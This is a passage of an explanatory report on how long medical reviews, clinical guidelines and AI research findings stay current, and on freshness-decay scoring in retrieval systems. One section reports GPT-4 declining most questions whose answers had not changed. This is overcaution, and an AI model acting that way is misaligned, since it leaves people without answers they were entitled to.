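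Reviews also lose coverage gradually. For the 60 reviews whose updates added trials that could be compared, Bashir and colleagues calculated the share of available trial participants that each original review covered. The median was 90 percent a year after publication and 74 percent when the reviewers searched again. Including the missing participants rarely changed the conclusion, but an agent that presents the original estimate as current would leave them out.

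Cochrane once expected authors to update their reviews every year. It relaxed this to every two years in 2000 and moved toward updating by need in 2016. By the end of 2018, the ongoing reviews in the 2003 group had gone a median of seven years without an update, and 36 of the 150 had gone ten years. Some of these reviews may address questions that are already settled. Others may have had a recent search that found nothing new, but Bastian and colleagues note that Cochrane reports such searches less visibly than it used to. An agent therefore loses useful information, because a recent search that found nothing new is a good reason to trust an old conclusion.

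### How long guidelines last

A guideline can also go out of date because a panel changes its advice, even if the evidence about a treatment stays the same. Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, assessed 17 guidelines from a US government agency. They surveyed members of the panels that had written them and searched for new evidence up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could reach no conclusion about one. They estimated that half of the guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years.

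*Median life span of a cohort* (Alderson, Alderson and Tan, 2014) reports a similar median life span of 60 months for guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), England's guideline body.

Other estimates are for individual recommendations. One covers 113 recommendations from four guidelines in Spain's national program, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. *Lifespan of COVID-19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,182 recommendations from NICE's COVID-19 guidelines. NICE maintained these as living guidelines, meaning that it kept searching for evidence and revised individual recommendations as needed.

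| Guidelines | Unit | Event that ended its life | Reported survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government agency (Shekelle and colleagues) | 17 whole guidelines | New evidence and expert judgment called for an update | 90% at 3.6 years, 50% at 5.8 years |
| NICE clinical guidelines (Alderson and colleagues) | Whole guidelines | The guideline was no longer up to date | 86% at 3 years, 50% at 5 years |
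| Spanish national program | 113 recommendations | A study appeared that could trigger an update | 92% at 1 year, 78% at 4 years |
| NICE COVID-19 living guidelines (McFarlane and colleagues) | 1,182 recommendations | NICE changed, merged or withdrew the recommendation | 50% at 739 days |

A guideline with a half-life of five years may contain outdated advice much earlier. The four Spanish guidelines had 249 recommendations, or about 62 each. If 8 percent needed updating within a year, as in the sample, each guideline would have about five outdated recommendations by then, though few readers would call the whole guideline obsolete. An agent that quotes one recommendation should therefore check the evidence for that recommendation instead of relying on the guideline's status.

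New studies reversed the direction of only one of the 25 Spanish recommendations that needed updating, the one on drug treatment for depression, so needing an update rarely meant that the advice was wrong. Clinical experts and guideline specialists agreed only slightly more often than by chance on whether a new study was important enough to trigger an update.

Even in a fast-moving subject, strong recommendations can last. 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarizes medical research, describes a study of US cardiology guidelines, which found that about 80 percent of recommendations in the strongest class stayed the same in the next edition. Recommendations that rested on several randomized trials were the least likely to be dropped, weakened or reversed.

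### The effect of scheduled checks

The survival figures for whole guidelines do not fit a constant risk of going out of date. With a constant risk and a half-life of five years, 66 percent of NICE guidelines would have been current at three years, but the reported share was 86 percent. The share of US guidelines still current would have fallen to 90 percent in less than 11 months, but that took 3.6 years. In both cases, few guidelines seem to have gone out of date early and many soon afterwards.

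The timing of the checks may be part of the reason. NICE assessed its guidelines three years after publication, so it had few chances to declare one out of date sooner. Shekelle and colleagues checked all 17 US guidelines at about the same time. If they used the date of that check as the date each outdated guideline expired, guidelines that had expired earlier would seem to have lasted longer than they did. The same problem occurred in the original liver study.

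The Spanish failures are dated by the publication of the first study that could trigger an update, and they show no such delay. About 8 percent of recommendations failed in the first year after the search, and the yearly rate fell to about 4 percent of those remaining by the fourth. With only 25 failures, the fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the failure rate rose with age. The NICE curve may therefore partly reflect the lack of earlier checks, so an agent that used it to judge a two-year-old guideline could be too confident.

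### COVID-19 recommendations withdrawn in blocks

The COVID-19 guidelines should have avoided this problem, because NICE searched for new evidence every week and checked the progress of relevant trials every month. It published changes an average of 29 days after deciding to update a recommendation. Even so, the survival curve has an unusual shape.

McFarlane and colleagues report 0.0015463 updates or withdrawals per recommendation per day. Under a constant hazard, the median lifetime is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by this rate:

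0.693 / 0.0015463 = 448 days

The reported median is 739 days. A constant hazard would also have ended a quarter of the recommendations by day 186 and three quarters by day 897, but the reported figures are 332 and 781 days. The recommendations therefore lasted longer than expected at first, and then survival fell from 50 to 25 percent in six weeks.

The dates suggest that NICE ended many recommendations at once. It published its first COVID-19 guidelines on 20 March 2020, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). One of these, NICE's *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2020) on dialysis, has a withdrawal notice dated May 2022. Any recommendation published on 20 March 2020 and withdrawn in May 2022 lasted between 772 and 802 days. Three quarters of the treatment recommendations had ended by day 775, three quarters of those on organizing services by day 781, and three quarters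 of those on diagnosis by day 795, all within that range.

An earlier block of recommendations probably ended because of a merger. The Intensive Care Society's *NICE COVID-19 Rapid Guideline* (2021) announced a single guideline on 23 March 2021 that brought together existing recommendations on managing the disease. This was 368 days after the first guidelines, the same as the median lifetime of recommendations on diagnosis. NICE said that people had trouble finding guidance spread over several products. It also reviewed the content and updated it where needed, but McFarlane and colleagues counted any recommendation that moved into another guideline as having ended, even if the advice stayed the same.

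Some withdrawals reflected changed circumstances rather than new evidence. The NHS's *Updated COVID-19 rapid guideline (NG170)* reports that NICE withdrew advice on limiting transplant services for people with cystic fibrosis because the emergency measures were no longer needed. The advice may have been right when NICE issued it. The event count also includes 163 minor updates, which could be as small as an added hyperlink.

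Blocks also distort the comparison between treatments. The daily rate of updates and withdrawals was only 22 percent higher for drug recommendations than for those on other treatments, such as breathing support and rehabilitation (0.00194 compared with 0.00159). But drug recommendations had a median lifetime of 335 days, compared with 775 days for the others, which makes drug advice seem to expire more than twice as fast.

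The medians differ so much because more than half of the non-drug recommendations survived until day 775, when a single large withdrawal or merger cut their survival to 25 percent or less. That day is therefore both their median and the age by which three quarters had ended. Drug recommendations failed at a slightly higher rate early on, which was enough to put their median more than a year earlier.

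Most of the 1,182 recommendations are also a poor guide to how fast research expires, because about 91 percent rested on committee consensus and more than half concerned the organization of services. Only 58 treatment recommendations rested on quantitative evidence alone. Their median lifetime was 205 days, shorter than the 307 days that their rate of updates and withdrawals would imply if that rate were constant. Such a short lifetime fits a new disease for which trials were quickly replacing early guesses. But the median depends on only 28 updates and withdrawals, and it would be a mistake to apply it to treatments for high blood pressure.

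### Why medical knowledge has no single half-life

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Reviewers finish searching for trials of a drug in January 2015 and publish in July 2016. They conclude that the drug prevents heart attacks and estimate a 30 percent reduction. A guideline panel recommends it in January 2017. A large trial in January 2018 lowers the pooled estimate to 12 percent, and in January 2021 the panel recommends a better drug instead. The reviewers' conclusion that the old drug prevents heart attacks is still true at the end of 2026.

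The review lasted 18 months from publication to the updating signal, or three years from the search to the signal. The recommendation lasted four years. The conclusion that the drug works has lasted more than ten years and would be censored in a survival study. These lifetimes are all correct, but they differ in the unit tracked, the event that counts as expiry and the starting date. A half-life for "medical knowledge" can't be interpreted unless it specifies all three.

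Half of systematic reviews need updating, and half of guidelines are out of date, after about five years. It takes far longer for half of their conclusions to turn out to be wrong. The medical-school saying that half of what students learn will be wrong within five years conflates these measures.

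## Predicting how long a particular claim will last

The half-lives measured in medicine describe groups of claims, but a research agent usually has to judge one claim at a time. For example, it may need to decide whether to rely on a single review from three years ago. The agent can estimate the chance that the review is already out of date, though nobody can predict exactly when a review will expire.

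To predict how long a claim will last, the agent picks a reference class, a group of similar claims whose survival researchers have measured. It starts with the hazard of that class, adjusts it for features of the claim that affect the risk, and reports the result with its uncertainty.

### Choosing a reference class

Every claim belongs to many classes. A review concluding that a drug cuts the risk of stroke by 30 percent is a medical conclusion (half-life roughly 45 years), a systematic review (roughly 5.5 years) and a review of a cardiovascular topic (roughly two years). The cases in a narrower class resemble the claim more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the class's hazard is less certain.

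How long a claim lasts can depend more on what counts as failure than on the subject. An agent should start from the 5.5-year median for updating signals if the question is how much a drug lowers the risk, and from the half-lives of 29 to 73 years for changed Cochrane conclusions if the question is whether the drug works. The Cochrane half-lives are five to 13 times as long as that median, while a cardiovascular topic shortens the half-life by a factor of less than three.

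### Adjusting the hazard

With a constant hazard, the 5.5-year median gives:

0.693 / 5.5 = 0.126 per year

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* reported hazard ratios of 2.70 for cardiovascular topics and 2.15 for heterogeneity among a review's trials. An agent can multiply the hazard of a review going out of date by each ratio that applies.

| Review | Hazard per year | Median time to a signal | No signal after two years |
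|---|---|---|---|
| Average review | 0.126 | 5.5 years | 78% |
| Cardiovascular topic | 0.340 | 2.0 years | 51% |
| Cardiovascular topic with heterogeneity | 0.731 | 0.95 years | 23% |

The first row fits the data well, since 77 percent of the reviews had no signal after two years. The other rows are less reliable because the shortcut makes two errors.

The hazard ratio compares cardiovascular reviews with other reviews, but the 5.5-year median comes from all 100 reviews, including the cardiovascular ones, so the starting hazard is too high. If a fifth of the reviews were cardiovascular, the others would need a half-life of about 6.8 years for the whole group to have a median of 5.5 years, and the cardiovascular ones would have a half-life of 2.5 years instead of two. If two fifths of the reviews in every subject were also heterogeneous, the median for a heterogeneous cardiovascular review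 would be 1.6 years instead of 0.95.

The shortcut also assumes that the two factors act independently. Trials of heart drugs may disagree more often than other trials. If so, and researchers estimate each ratio separately, both ratios will include some of the same extra risk, and multiplying them will count it twice. Estimating the ratios together avoids this, but multiplying them is still correct only if heterogeneity raises the risk by the same factor in cardiology as in other subjects.

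The estimate would be very uncertain even without these errors. If we combine the confidence intervals for the median and the two ratios, and assume their errors are independent, the 0.95-year median could be anywhere from about four months to two and a half years. The chance that a two-year-old review has had no signal could be anywhere from 2 to 58 percent.

Individual reviews also vary. Even if the median were exactly 0.95 years, one in ten of these reviews would get a signal within eight weeks, and one in ten would go more than three years without one. An agent should therefore report a rough probability instead of an expiry date. A rough probability is often enough to decide whether to search for newer trials, because the search is worthwhile whether the chance of a signal is 50 or 90 percent.

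### Borrowing strength from a larger class

Suppose that researchers have followed a few reviews of one rare heart condition for a total of five review-years, and none has had a signal. The measured hazard is zero, which would mean that these reviews last forever. Statisticians avoid such results by pulling the estimate for a small class toward the estimate for a larger one, which they call borrowing strength. One simple formula is:

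h = (d + w × H) / (T + w)

Here d is the number of failures in the small class, T is the number of years it was observed, H is the hazard of the larger class, and w is the number of years of observation that the larger class counts for. With H at 0.126 and w at 20, the hazard for the rare condition is 0.10 instead of zero, and the half-life is 6.9 years.

The more data there is on the small class, the less the larger one affects the estimate. Three failures in eight years would give a half-life of 1.8 years on their own and 3.5 years after borrowing from the larger class. Thirty failures in 80 years would also give 1.8 years on their own, but only 2.1 years after borrowing.

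The weight w should depend on how much the hazards of small classes differ. In the standard model behind this formula, w is H divided by the variance of those hazards, so a standard deviation of about 0.08 gives a w of 20. If the hazards differed less, the larger class should get more weight.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) extends this idea to several levels. A new patient's blood pressure reading is first given the lifetime typical of its hospital setting, and the estimate for a new setting draws on blood pressure readings in general. As data on the patient accumulates, the estimate comes to depend on that data instead. A reading expires when a meaningfully different one replaces it, while a repeat of the same value counts as a check and resets its age to zero.

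Karhade also tracked 11,157 facts through successive versions of 107 Wikipedia articles. Entries in the summary boxes lasted a median of ten years, compared with about six weeks for opening sentences. These figures partly reflect rewording, because an editor can rewrite a sentence without changing the fact it states.

In every group of Wikipedia facts that changed at all, the hazard fell with age, with fitted Weibull shapes from 0.17 to 0.70. Karhade interprets this as the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. The corrected liver data instead gave a shape of about 2, which means the hazard rose with age.

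However, a group that mixes short-lived and permanent facts can also show a falling hazard, even though no single fact has become safer. Karhade's simulated data suggests that this is a real problem. One type of fact had a hazard that rose with age (a shape of 1.2), but the fitted shape was 0.90, which implies a falling hazard. Either way, if a claim has lasted a long time, that is some evidence that it belongs to a durable kind.

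### Predicting durations with a language model

Nobody has measured a hazard ratio for most of the claims an agent will encounter. A language model might instead estimate a claim's lifetime from its wording. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found an early sign that this could work. They trained a model on news from 2010 to 2018, labeling each text with its year, and then asked it about years up to 2029. The model's confidence in the 2018 answers fell faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for those that had not.

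Zhang and Choi (2023) defined the task of fact duration prediction in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*. A system is given a fact and predicts how long it will stay true. For example, the statement that the last Summer Olympics took place in Athens stays true for four years.

They used BERT, a 2018 language model that learned by filling in missing words. They added the word "lasting" and two blanks to each fact, with one blank for a number and the other for a unit of time. A small network then turned BERT's internal representation of the blanks into a duration. One version of the system predicted a single duration, and another gave probabilities for 13 durations from seconds to centuries.

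For training, the researchers took 11,708 facts from a dataset built on Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ended. They measured how long each fact lasted as the time from the start of one answer to the start of the next. They also tried about 24,000 news passages that mention a duration, such as a goalkeeper's 12-month contract. The Wikidata facts worked far better for predicting how long the answers to people's search questions would last, probably because their durations were more similar to those of the answers.

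The trained system predicted 65 percent of durations to within three years, compared with 11 percent for a baseline that always guessed the average duration. That baseline was weak because a few very long-lived facts can pull an average far above the typical value. Most facts in these questions changed every one to ten years, and always guessing four years would be within three years of the answer for every fact that lasted between one and seven. The system's average error was still about 8.4 years, compared with 10.6 for the baseline, so the system must have missed some durations by decades.

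### Turning a duration into a confidence level

Zhang and Choi then tested whether predicted durations could help systems trained on answers from 2018 when they were given the same questions in 2021. By then, 157 of the 322 answers had changed. Accuracy fell from 36 to 17 percent for T5, which answers from memory, and from 38 to 17 percent for DPR, which looks up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Both systems remained as confident as before because neither adjusted for the elapsed time.

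The researchers' rule compares this gap, m, with the predicted duration, d. If the gap is longer than the duration, the system should lower its confidence. The version that predicts a single duration cuts confidence to zero at that point. The version that gives probabilities lowers it gradually:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(d ≥ m)

P(d ≥ m) is the probability that the fact lasts at least as long as the gap. If the gap is three years, and a system is 80 percent confident in a fact that has a 30 percent chance of lasting less than that, the system's adjusted confidence is 56 percent (0.8 × 0.7). This probability works like a survival curve, except that the model predicts it for a single fact.

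The gradual version reduced calibration error, the average difference between a system's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.265 to 0.131 for T5 (51 percent) and from 0.433 to 0.235 for DPR (46 percent). Zhang and Choi describe the reduction as 50 to 60 percent, but the DPR figure falls below that range. A variant that used the expected duration reduced the error by 59 percent for DPR but only 36 percent for T5.

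Lowering confidence by the same amount for every answer, without knowing which facts were short-lived, gave nearly two thirds of this improvement for T5 and nearly nine tenths for DPR. An agent that knows only that its information is three years old can therefore correct much of its overconfidence.

Predictions for individual facts can still help an agent choose which answers to present. The researchers set a confidence threshold above which 55 percent of answers were right in 2018. In 2021, only 22 percent of DPR's answers above the threshold were right. Lowering confidence by the same amount for every answer raised this to 26 percent, while adjusting it by each fact's predicted duration raised it to 44 percent. For T5, however, using the predicted durations worked slightly worse than lowering confidence equally.

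Predicted durations can also help a model decide when to search. In one test, T5 answered from memory unless its answer had at least a 50 percent chance of having changed. In that case, DPR looked up the answer in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. This gave 20.5 percent accuracy while looking up answers to fewer than half of the questions, slightly better than the 19.6 percent from looking up every answer.

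### When the start date matters

The rule doesn't account for when a fact began. If a model learns a governor's name at a random point in a four-year term, two years of the term remain on average. Three years later, the name has a one-in-four chance of still being right, but the rule leaves the model's confidence unchanged because three years is shorter than the term.

Zhang and Choi acknowledge the problem and give an example. In their 2018 data, the correct answer to the question of when a volcano last erupted in Iceland was 2010. Their model predicted that this answer would last ten years, longer than the three-year gap, so the rule kept confidence high. But a volcano erupted again in March 2021. Adding ten years to the 2010 start date would have put the expiry in 2020 and caught the error.

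For a volcano, this would have been partly luck. If a volcano erupts at a constant average rate of once every ten years, the chance of an eruption in the next three years is 26 percent, no matter when it last erupted. The rule is wrong here mainly because it treats ten years as a fixed lifetime instead of an average. The start date matters most for facts that change on a schedule, such as terms of office. Few published findings change on a schedule, so the date a finding was last checked is usually more useful than its start date.

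### What newer models achieve

Zhang and Choi also put their questions to GPT-4, telling it that its knowledge ended in September 2021 and that the date was now May 2023. It declined to answer 95 percent of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also 79 percent of those whose answers had not. It took account of the age of its knowledge but was poor at identifying which answers were likely to have changed.

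*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 newer models on the easier task of judging whether the answer to a question is stable or changes over time. It used 4,757 questions in seven languages, most of them from users of a chat assistant. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of cases a model finds with how often the cases it identifies are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

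| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.637 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Small classifier trained for the task | 0.906 |

A model's uncertainty about its answer was a much weaker predictor of whether the answer changes, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.35. An agent should therefore ask directly whether a fact is likely to change, or use a trained classifier, rather than rely on how sure the model seems. The general-purpose models tested are now several generations old, so their scores probably understate what current models can do. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can tell a fact that lasts two years from one that lasts twenty.

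Age alone does badly at picking out wrong answers. *Chronofy* (2026) describes a system that gives each passage a validity score, which falls exponentially with the passage's age. In a test with 897 questions about news, using these scores to separate right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.479. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The language model's own confidence did only a little better, at 0.556. The test may have disadvantaged the method, because every passage was already relevant and the validity scores varied little. But the method also used the same decay rate for all news, so it could not distinguish a lasting fact from a fleeting one of the same age.

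Information about newer trials helps predict whether updating a systematic review will change its conclusion. Bashir and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to make this prediction. Its AUROC was 0.65 without detailed information about the new trials and 0.71 with it, and the sizes of those trials were the most useful information. *A rule based approach for automatically extracting data* (2021) reached an AUROC of 0.80. Its most useful feature was a coverage score, which appears to measure how much of the available trial evidence the original review included.

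The chance that a classifier's warning is correct depends on how often conclusions change in the updates it is used on. The better of the two 2019 classifiers caught 75 percent of the changed conclusions, and 43 percent of its warnings were correct. But 32 percent of the updates in that study changed a conclusion, compared with about 4 percent of ordinary Cochrane updates. If the classifier made errors at the same rates on ordinary updates, only about 6 percent of its warnings would be correct, so an agent that treated each warning as a 43 percent risk would greatly overestimate the chance of a changed conclusion.

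### Findings about AI systems

Findings about AI can expire much faster than those about medicine, because companies replace the systems that researchers test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. When each study came out, the newest model in it was a median of 281 days old, with a range from 11 to 939 days. Thirty-five included at least one model family that already had a successor. Only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model.

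The newest model tested had a median age of 395 days in journal articles and 56 days in preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. But neither preprints nor fast journal publication guarantees recent evidence. In three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old. One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, and the newest model in that paper was about 287 days old.

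Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety and coded them with only an AI model's help, so these figures can't represent the whole field. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a much larger audit, supports the general picture. It identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and compared the models they tested with the best available at the time. The comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year.

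The size of that gap depends heavily on estimated test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Just 18.4 percent of the papers with full text available stated when the tests took place, much lower than the share of Cochrane reviews that give a search date. An agent therefore often can't find the evidence date of an AI study, but the release date of the newest model tested is the earliest possible date for the tests on that model.

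Broadly worded conclusions make this worse. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A study may correctly report that one model failed at a diagnosis in 2024, while its abstract implies that AI cannot diagnose patients.

Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from claim currency, the extent to which a conclusion is still supported after the things it describes have changed. Two conclusions from the same study can differ in currency, so Iacono sorts claims into four types.

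| Type of claim | Example | When it is likely to expire |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | AI cannot do a certain task | After a major new model or a large change in how researchers test it |
| Behavior of a deployed product | A chatbot refuses certain requests | When the company changes the product or its policies |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | A model makes a certain kind of mistake | Varies, since a pattern may persist even when scores improve |
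| Effects on people and institutions | Students trust a chatbot too much | Often more slowly, but the effect may still depend on the model |

These types could serve as reference classes, but nobody has measured their hazard rates. Iacono rightly declines to give a universal decay rate and uses "half-lives" in the title only as a metaphor. The audit measured how old the models were, not whether the conclusions had become wrong, so the 281 days is not a half-life.

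Time is also a crude measure of change in AI. Of two models released 200 days ago, one may have had three successors and the other none. The same model can perform very differently with a search tool or more time to reason. For a claim about current capabilities, an agent should check how many models have come out since the test and whether the researchers let the model use the tools people now use with it.

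### FrontierMath Tier 4

A mathematics benchmark shows how quickly a claim about capabilities can expire. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes 50 research-level problems, some of which could take experts weeks to solve. When the benchmark launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. GPT-5 Pro later raised the record to 13 percent, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro.

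In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, in the technology outlet QbitAI). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98 percent.

The first and last scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a January 2026 correction to two problems that had affected earlier scores. Two problems account for only about four percentage points, so such corrections can't explain a rise of more than 90 points.

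The claim that the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems in July 2025 is still true. The claim that AI could solve fewer than one in ten expired once GPT-5 Pro reached 13 percent. The claim that AI could not solve most of the problems was still correct when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent, but it had expired by September 2026. How long a claim about a threshold lasts depends on how far the best score is from the threshold and how fast scores are rising, so a constant hazard is a poor model for it.

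Negative conclusions outlasted positive ones in the liver study, but negative claims about what AI can do tend to expire sooner than positive ones. A claim that no AI system can do a task becomes false as soon as one system does it, while a claim that a particular model solved a particular problem remains true. An agent that finds a 2025 paper saying AI cannot do something should look for newer results before repeating the claim. If it finds none, it should name the model tested and the date of the test instead of generalizing about what AI can do today.

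## How retrieval systems turn age into a score

A research agent reads only a few of the documents that a search returns, so the ranking largely determines which claims it can weigh. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question from documents that a search system fetches. Many of these systems rank documents only by how closely they match the question, while others also add a decay score, which falls as a document gets older.

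### Combining similarity and age

Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses a typical formula:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age/h)

Similarity measures how close a document's meaning is to the question's, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Freshness starts at 1 and halves every h days. The weight α sets how much similarity counts relative to freshness. Grofsky's defaults, meant for security logs, are an α of 0.7 and a half-life of 14 days. Grofsky advises a longer half-life for stable material such as technical documentation.

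Suppose a search finds two papers, a close match from five years ago and a looser match from last week.

| Paper | Similarity | Age | Score, h = 14 days | Score, h = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.80 | 5 years | 0.560 | 0.710 |
| Newer | 0.55 | 1 week | 0.597 | 0.684 |

With the 14-day half-life, the older paper gets 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.560 for similarity and practically nothing for freshness. The newer one gets 0.385 for similarity and 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.212 for freshness, so it ranks higher with a total of 0.597. With a half-life of five years, the older paper gets 0.150 for freshness and the newer one 0.299, so the older paper ranks higher, 0.710 to 0.684.

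The choice of half-life therefore decides the ranking, and a shorter half-life doesn't always help the newer paper. The newer paper ranks higher for any half-life between about nine days and 3.9 years. Below nine days, even a week-old paper has lost too much freshness to outrank the older one.

A 14-day half-life also makes little sense for research. Freshness falls to about 1 percent after three months, so the formula favors papers from the last few weeks but gives a paper from last year almost the same freshness score as one from 1985.

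With an α of 0.7, age often counts for more than 30 percent of the decision and can easily determine the order of documents on the same topic, because their similarity scores tend to be close. In Grofsky's collection of software vulnerability reports, the relevant reports for each question had similarity scores with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.10. Freshness can add as much as 0.3 to the total score, which is equivalent to a difference of 0.43 in similarity, or more than four standard deviations.

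### Where the simple formula failed

Grofsky tested whether the newest relevant document appeared in the top ten results. Ranking by similarity alone never put it there. On artificial security logs, the formula put it there for all three questions, but the entries on each topic were so alike that the formula was in effect sorting them by date. An earlier version of the paper reported that the formula failed on these logs once α reached 0.9. Grofsky could not reproduce that result, and in the revised version the formula still works at 0.95.

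With its default settings, the formula failed on both questions about 849,579 logon records. It succeeded only after Grofsky cut α to 0.3 and the half-life to three days. On 4,500 vulnerability reports, it found the newest relevant report for two of five questions with the defaults and for three with an α of 0.3. However, the share of the top ten results that were on topic fell from 84 percent with similarity alone to 76 percent with the defaults and 68 percent with an α of 0.3. Grofsky picked the best settings after seeing the results on these few questions, so they may do worse on new ones.

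Many systems save time by applying the age formula only to the 50 most similar documents. This would have excluded the newest relevant vulnerability report for four of the five questions. For a question about privilege escalation, the newest report ranked 2,173rd by similarity, and even the stronger age weight raised it only to 104th. An agent that needs the latest evidence should run a separate search sorted by date, because the age formula can't recover a document that the first search left out.

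Finding the newest document is a reasonable goal for a security team that wants the latest vulnerability, but a weaker one for a research agent, because the newest study on a question may be small or badly designed.

### Learning the weight from examples

Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Re3*, trained a system to balance similarity and time. It uses both how recent a document is and whether the document describes the date in the question. In a test on successive versions of documents from the HoH benchmark, the system ranked the right version first for 65 percent of questions, compared with 36 percent when similarity and time had equal weight. In a second test, which required choosing the latest weather forecast for a requested date, it succeeded 74 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for equal weights.

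An older method with a fixed bonus for freshness, tempRALM, came close to Re3 on the document versions. It ranked the right version first for 60 percent of questions, and it did better than Re3 on a measure that also gives credit when the right version ranks lower.

Re3 also handles documents with no date, which are common on the web, by labeling the date as missing instead of filling in a zero. Without this feature, first-place accuracy in the test on document versions fell from 65 to 41 percent. But both tests were designed to make the newest matching version the right answer, so they can't show whether Re3 would avoid a newer but weaker study.

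### Different decay rates for different facts

*Chronofy* allows each type of fact to have its own decay rate, β:

weight = source reliability × confidence × exp(−β × age)

The system discards evidence whose weight falls below a threshold. A β of zero keeps a fact forever, which suits a patient's blood type.

In the paper, β comes from how quickly the measured quantity changes. Suppose a patient's potassium level drifts back toward its average at rate r. The correlation between an old reading and the current level falls as exp(−r × age). The old reading explains a share of the variation in the current level equal to the square of this correlation, exp(−2r × age), so β should be 2r. For example, if the correlation halves in a week, a week-old reading explains a quarter of the variation. This reasoning suits measurements of things that change. If a drug's effect stays the same, r is zero and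 a trial of the drug gets no discount for age.

In a test with 330,827 questions about political events, decay raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.197 to 0.293. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Ranking by recency alone scored 0.105. The gain came from using a single decay rate, β = 0.3, for every type of event. The best rates for individual types ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, but using 0.5 for every type still scored 0.292. The test is good evidence for using some decay, but gives little reason to think separate rates would add much.

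A test on the records of 100 patients gives more support to separate rates. The best β was zero for diagnoses and 0.05 for laboratory results. For vital signs it was 0.001, although the paper elsewhere suggests a β of about 5. Unless the two figures use different units of time, the suggested value was about 5,000 times too high.

*Chronofy* also tested whether better retrieval led to better answers to its news questions. A language model answered 45 percent correctly when the system ranked passages by similarity, but only 38 percent when it favored the newest ones. Accuracy rose to 49 percent when the system was given each question's date and favored the passages closest to it. When the system had to extract the date itself, accuracy was 46 percent, because it found a date in only 38 percent of questions. An agent should therefore measure the age of evidence from the question's date rather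 than from today.

The system also caps its confidence in an answer at the weight of the stalest evidence behind it. If the cap is too low, the system requests new data instead of answering, which for a research agent would mean another search. The cap makes sense if the answer depends on every piece of evidence, as when a doctor needs both a patient's body weight and kidney function to choose a dose. It doesn't work when sources independently support the same claim. If a 2025 trial confirms one from 1995, citing both would lead to a lower cap than citing only the newer one, even though two agreeing trials are better evidence than one.

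### Weibull freshness

Karhade turns the Weibull survival curve into a freshness score:

freshness = exp(−(age/τ)^κ)

Here τ is the age at which freshness has fallen to 37 percent, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The table shows freshness for three values of κ, each with a half-life of five years.

| Age | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 73% | 87% | 97% |
| 5 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
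| 20 years | 25% | 6% | Under 0.01% |

The middle column is ordinary exponential decay. A κ of 0.5 suits claims that often fail early but tend to last if they survive the early period. With a κ of 2, a twenty-year-old study gets almost no weight.

Karhade's system learns τ and κ from how long earlier values lasted. In an invented example, a doctor asks about a melanoma patient's current status. A genetic mutation recorded 160 days ago has a τ of 3,847 days, so its freshness is 0.95. Treatments have a τ of 98 days. The treatment that began ten days ago gets 0.90, and the one it replaced, recorded 130 days ago, gets 0.27. The system ranks the current treatment first, then the mutation, then the old treatment. All the blood pressure readings score zero, including the latest, which is 102 days old. The doctor might still prefer an old reading with a date on it to none.

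The readings vanish because Karhade multiplies similarity by freshness, whereas Grofsky adds them. With a half-life of five years, multiplication gives the older paper in the earlier example a score of 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and the newer one 0.55, so the newer one ranks first. The older paper would need a half-life of more than nine years to rank first. A half-life chosen for one formula can therefore give the opposite ranking in another.

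Karhade tested retrieval only on synthetic data, with 200 questions. The main measure, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results are near the top. Ignoring age scored 0.274, a single decay rate for every fact scored 0.015, and the full learned version scored 0.260. The learned version put slightly more current facts in the top five than ignoring age did, but its mean reciprocal rank was much lower (0.268 compared with 0.457). This is a weak result, especially since the synthetic facts had the kind of lifetimes the system assumes.

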